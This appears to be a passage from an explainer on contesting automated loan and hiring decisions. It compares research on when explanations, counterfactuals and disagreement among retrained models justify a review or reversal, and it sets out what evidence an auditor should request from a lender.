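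Many lenders also combine a score with a loan officer's review. Under the official commentary, the reasons given for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who fails the score, fixes the cited problem and passes may only then learn that the loan officer objects to something else. Both notices would be accurate and would comply with the rule.

### Contesting a decision

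Someone who seeks recourse takes the refusal as given and looks for a way to change the next decision, while someone who contests a refusal claims that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations don't provide enough evidence for such a claim.

Suppose a classifier refuses a loan, and LIME shows that asking for a larger one would have improved the applicant's chances. This looks absurd, and the applicant might cite it as proof that the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the applicant's intuition is right and LIME's approximation is accurate enough, this shows only that the model gets a probability wrong somewhere near this case. The refusal may still be correct. They reach similar conclusions about counterfactual explanations and about rules that usually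 hold near the applicant's case.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would count for more:

- The lender's record contains an error, and correcting it would reverse the decision.
- The applicant has relevant information that the model did not consider, and it would change the decision.
- Other models, trained in the same way and performing about as well, would have approved the loan.

If other such models disagree about an applicant, that is a good reason for someone to review the case, but it does not show what the review should conclude. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. A model drawn at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that person, because one of the two groups must be mistaken. This does not mean the lender's refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 30 models that would approve may be the mistaken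 ones. Comparing the decisions of the spring and autumn models would reveal nothing, because both refuse the applicant and differ only in the reason.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more favourable to counterfactual explanations, at least in cases of discrimination. If a company's model would have offered someone an interview had they been white and otherwise the same, that person has a strong basis for demanding that the company revoke its decision. This holds even if one more year of experience would also have got them the interview, or if experience was, by some measure, the main reason for the rejection.

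Much of the apparent conflict comes from different standards of proof. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, whereas Huang and Grote ask only what would justify a review. They also consider different faults. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the decision misjudged the applicant, and deliberately leave discrimination aside. A model could correctly predict whether someone will repay and still have used a factor the law forbids. A faithful counterfactual explanation is then direct evidence of the fault, because the complaint is about what the output depended on.

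The right counterfactual is hard to get in practice. An applicant who wants recourse needs to hear about things they can change, but evidence of discrimination usually involves things they cannot, such as race, sex or age. The software normally searches for a small or convenient change, and a lender could choose whichever result is least embarrassing. Checking one protected characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject a job applicant if only their race or only their sex were different, but offer an interview if both were. The number of combinations to check doubles with each added characteristic.

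They describe another applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to include a threshold she knew she already met. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

Huang and Grote would let people run a limited number of their own queries on the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is meant to protect other people's data and make the model harder to copy. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people test alternative inputs. They think the GDPR arguably already gives people the right to do this, see their data, submit further evidence and learn how uncertain the decision was. The GDPR does protect the right to contest certain automated decisions and to express a point of view. Courts have not yet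 settled whether it also covers access to the model and the predictions of alternative models, as Freiesleben and colleagues claim.

### What an auditor should request

Attribution scores alone are weak evidence that a lender's model is fair, because someone can build a biased classifier that yields innocent-looking explanations, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2019. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that does not depend on the lender's own explanations:

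| What the auditor wants to know | What to request |
|---|---|
| Does the decision depend on a given factor? | The ability to run the whole decision system, including any automatic refusal rules, on inputs that the auditor chooses |
| Did the system have the right facts? | Each sampled applicant's record exactly as the system received it |
| Would an equally good model have decided differently? | Decisions on the same applicants from a set of retrained models, including any that disagree |
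| Would acting on the stated reason work? | A rerun of refused cases with the suggested change and its likely effects on other entries |
| Could a permitted factor stand in for a forbidden one? | Data on how inputs, approvals and errors differ between protected groups |
| How did the lender choose the reasons? | The comparison group, the explanation method and its settings, and the test of accuracy that the lender chose in advance |

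The lender should choose the test in advance because tests of faithfulness can disagree.

Access to the decision system comes first, because it lets the auditor check most of the lender's other claims. The auditor also has to confirm that the lender really uses that system. One way is to rerun past applications, chosen without warning the lender, and compare the results with the decisions that applicants received at the time.

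Even full access doesn't reveal all of a model's errors, because the lender knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. An auditor who compares errors between groups using only approved loans would therefore miss the creditworthy applicants the model rejected.
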